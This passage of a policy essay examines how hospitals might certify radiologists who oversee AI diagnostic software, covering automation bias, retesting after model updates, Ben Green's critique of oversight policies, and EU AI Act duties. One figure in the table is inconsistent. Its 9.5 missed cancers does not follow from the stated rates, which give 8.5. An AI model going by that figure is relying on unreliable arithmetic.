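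Each radiologist also reads some of the scans without the software, several weeks before or after. If she misses a tumour both times, she needs more training in radiology. If she finds it alone but misses it when the AI has left it unmarked, she probably relied on the AI too much. In one experiment with this kind of design, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were due to automation bias. This suggests that the hospital would waste a lot of teaching if it treated every missed finding as a gap in medical knowledge. The figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, so it doesn't mean that AI made them worse overall.

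After the exam, radiologists take a 60-scan test every six months, with ten errors of each kind. A single low score on so few errors could be bad luck, so the hospital gives the radiologist a second test and also adds up results over time. Someone who fails again gets individual teaching, and a colleague checks her AI-assisted reports until she passes. Radiologists also retake the test after a long absence, or when second readings reveal a type of mistake that the exam didn't cover.

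The hardest trigger is a change in the model. Suppose the hospital has archived X-rays from 400 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. The old version of the software missed 40 of the cancers, and the new version misses only 24. But the old version found 14 of those 24, so the new version makes mistakes that the radiologists have never had to catch.

| | Old version | New version, equally good checking | New version, worse checking of new mistakes |
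|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the software | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of old mistakes the radiologist catches | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of new mistakes the radiologist catches | – | 75% | 50% |
| Missed by both | 10 | 6 | 9.5 |

If radiologists still catch three-quarters of the software's misses, the update reduces missed cancers from 10 to 6. If they catch only half of the new kind of miss, 9.5 cancers still get through, so patients get almost no benefit from a 40% improvement in the software. Certificates radiologists earned on the old version would not show this drop in detection.

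The hospital therefore runs every new version on the archive before using it. If the mistakes are mostly familiar, nobody has to retake anything. If more than, say, a quarter of them are new, each radiologist reads 20 scans that include the new mistakes. For 20 radiologists at five minutes a scan, that takes about 33 hours and costs about €3,300, which is little compared with the harm from a few missed cancers. This only works if the seller announces updates in advance, so the hospital should require notice in the contract. A certificate should also name the version it covers, or it will appear to cover software that its holder has never seen.

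### Does certification legitimise bad oversight?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument against relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, legitimise the use of flawed algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseer. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Article 14, which assumes that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research has found that they often do so badly.

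Certifying overseers could make it easier to blame them unfairly for AI failures. If a certified radiologist signs off on an AI system's mistake, the hospital can say that it chose a competent person, and the seller can say that its product had an overseer. The radiologist then takes the blame for a failure that may have been predictable from the software and her workload. An uncertified radiologist could also be blamed this way, but the certificate makes the blame look fairer.

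Under the Commission's draft guidelines, companies can't escape the AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer, because a system is classed the same way whether or not a person takes part in the decision (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The EU data protection law's restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing is more vulnerable, because a company might try to get around it by having someone approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps decisions provides no meaningful oversight, and that Article 14 of the AI Act requires more because it asks for oversight to be effective.

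One reply to Green is that regulators should certify the person, the tool and the workload together. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes research that groups the conditions for effective oversight into the system's technical design, the overseer's characteristics and the overseer's working circumstances. Testing only the person ignores the design and the circumstances. If the exam uses the real software at the real pace, a bad result may reflect a problem with the software or the pace, which the hospital can check by changing one of them and testing again.

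This reply is convincing only if the system can fail. If hardly any radiologists pass with a particular product, the hospital should stop using the product or change how it is used, rather than keep testing people until enough pass. Suppose each radiologist catches 60% of the software's errors, and passing requires catching 16 out of 20. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a hospital that tests 40 of them can expect to certify two, or about six if each gets three attempts. Any radiologist certified this way would still miss 40% of the errors.

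Green's proposal is fairly close to this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. A joint test of people and software could supply some of that evidence. It couldn't settle whether a government should use an algorithm for decisions such as who gets bail, because an overseer who catches every technical error may still be enforcing an unjust policy. For reading scans, where nearly everyone agrees on the goal, Green's argument is a strong reason to test oversight properly but not a reason to give up on it.

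### Time and authority to override

A certificate is valid only for the conditions under which its holder earned it. Suppose a radiologist passed while reading 12 scans an hour, and the hospital then raises her pace to 20 because it expects the AI to make that possible. She now has three minutes for each scan instead of five. Her certificate is weak evidence of how she will perform at that speed, so overseers should be retested when their workload changes, just as they are when the model changes. The certificate should state the maximum pace it covers.

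The software can also make disagreeing with the AI time-consuming. If accepting its output takes one click but rejecting it requires a four-minute written explanation, a radiologist who overrides it ten times a day spends 40 minutes writing explanations. At three minutes a scan, she falls more than 13 scans behind a colleague who accepts everything. Written explanations help the hospital find out what went wrong, but it should count the time as part of her work or require equally careful explanations from a sample of the radiologists who accept the AI's output.

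*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It recommends that overseers know they may override the system, that they train on cases it is known to get wrong, and that overriding not harm their careers where managers measure throughput. A course can supply only the practice cases and perhaps the knowledge that overrides are allowed. Radiologists will learn more about whether overriding harms their careers from what happened to colleagues who slowed down the work.

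Some overseers also see only a fraction of the decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* describes the overseer's role under Article 14 as monitoring a running system and being able to intervene, without taking part in each decision. If an overseer checks a random 10% of the output and catches 90% of the errors in it, she finds only 9% of all errors. More training could raise that to 10% at most. Checking twice as many decisions would raise it to 18%, if she has time to check them equally well, so an employer in this position should hire a second overseer before sending the first on another course.

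Employers can test authority more directly than by asking staff whether they feel free to object. A hospital could check how often managers reversed its radiologists' overrides of the AI, and whether those reversals were right. It could also run a drill in which a radiologist reports a serious fault in the software. The drill should measure how long she takes to reach someone who can suspend the software, because Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk. It should also test whether the department can get through the rest of the day's scans without AI. If it can't, managers will be reluctant to let her stop the software when the fault is real.
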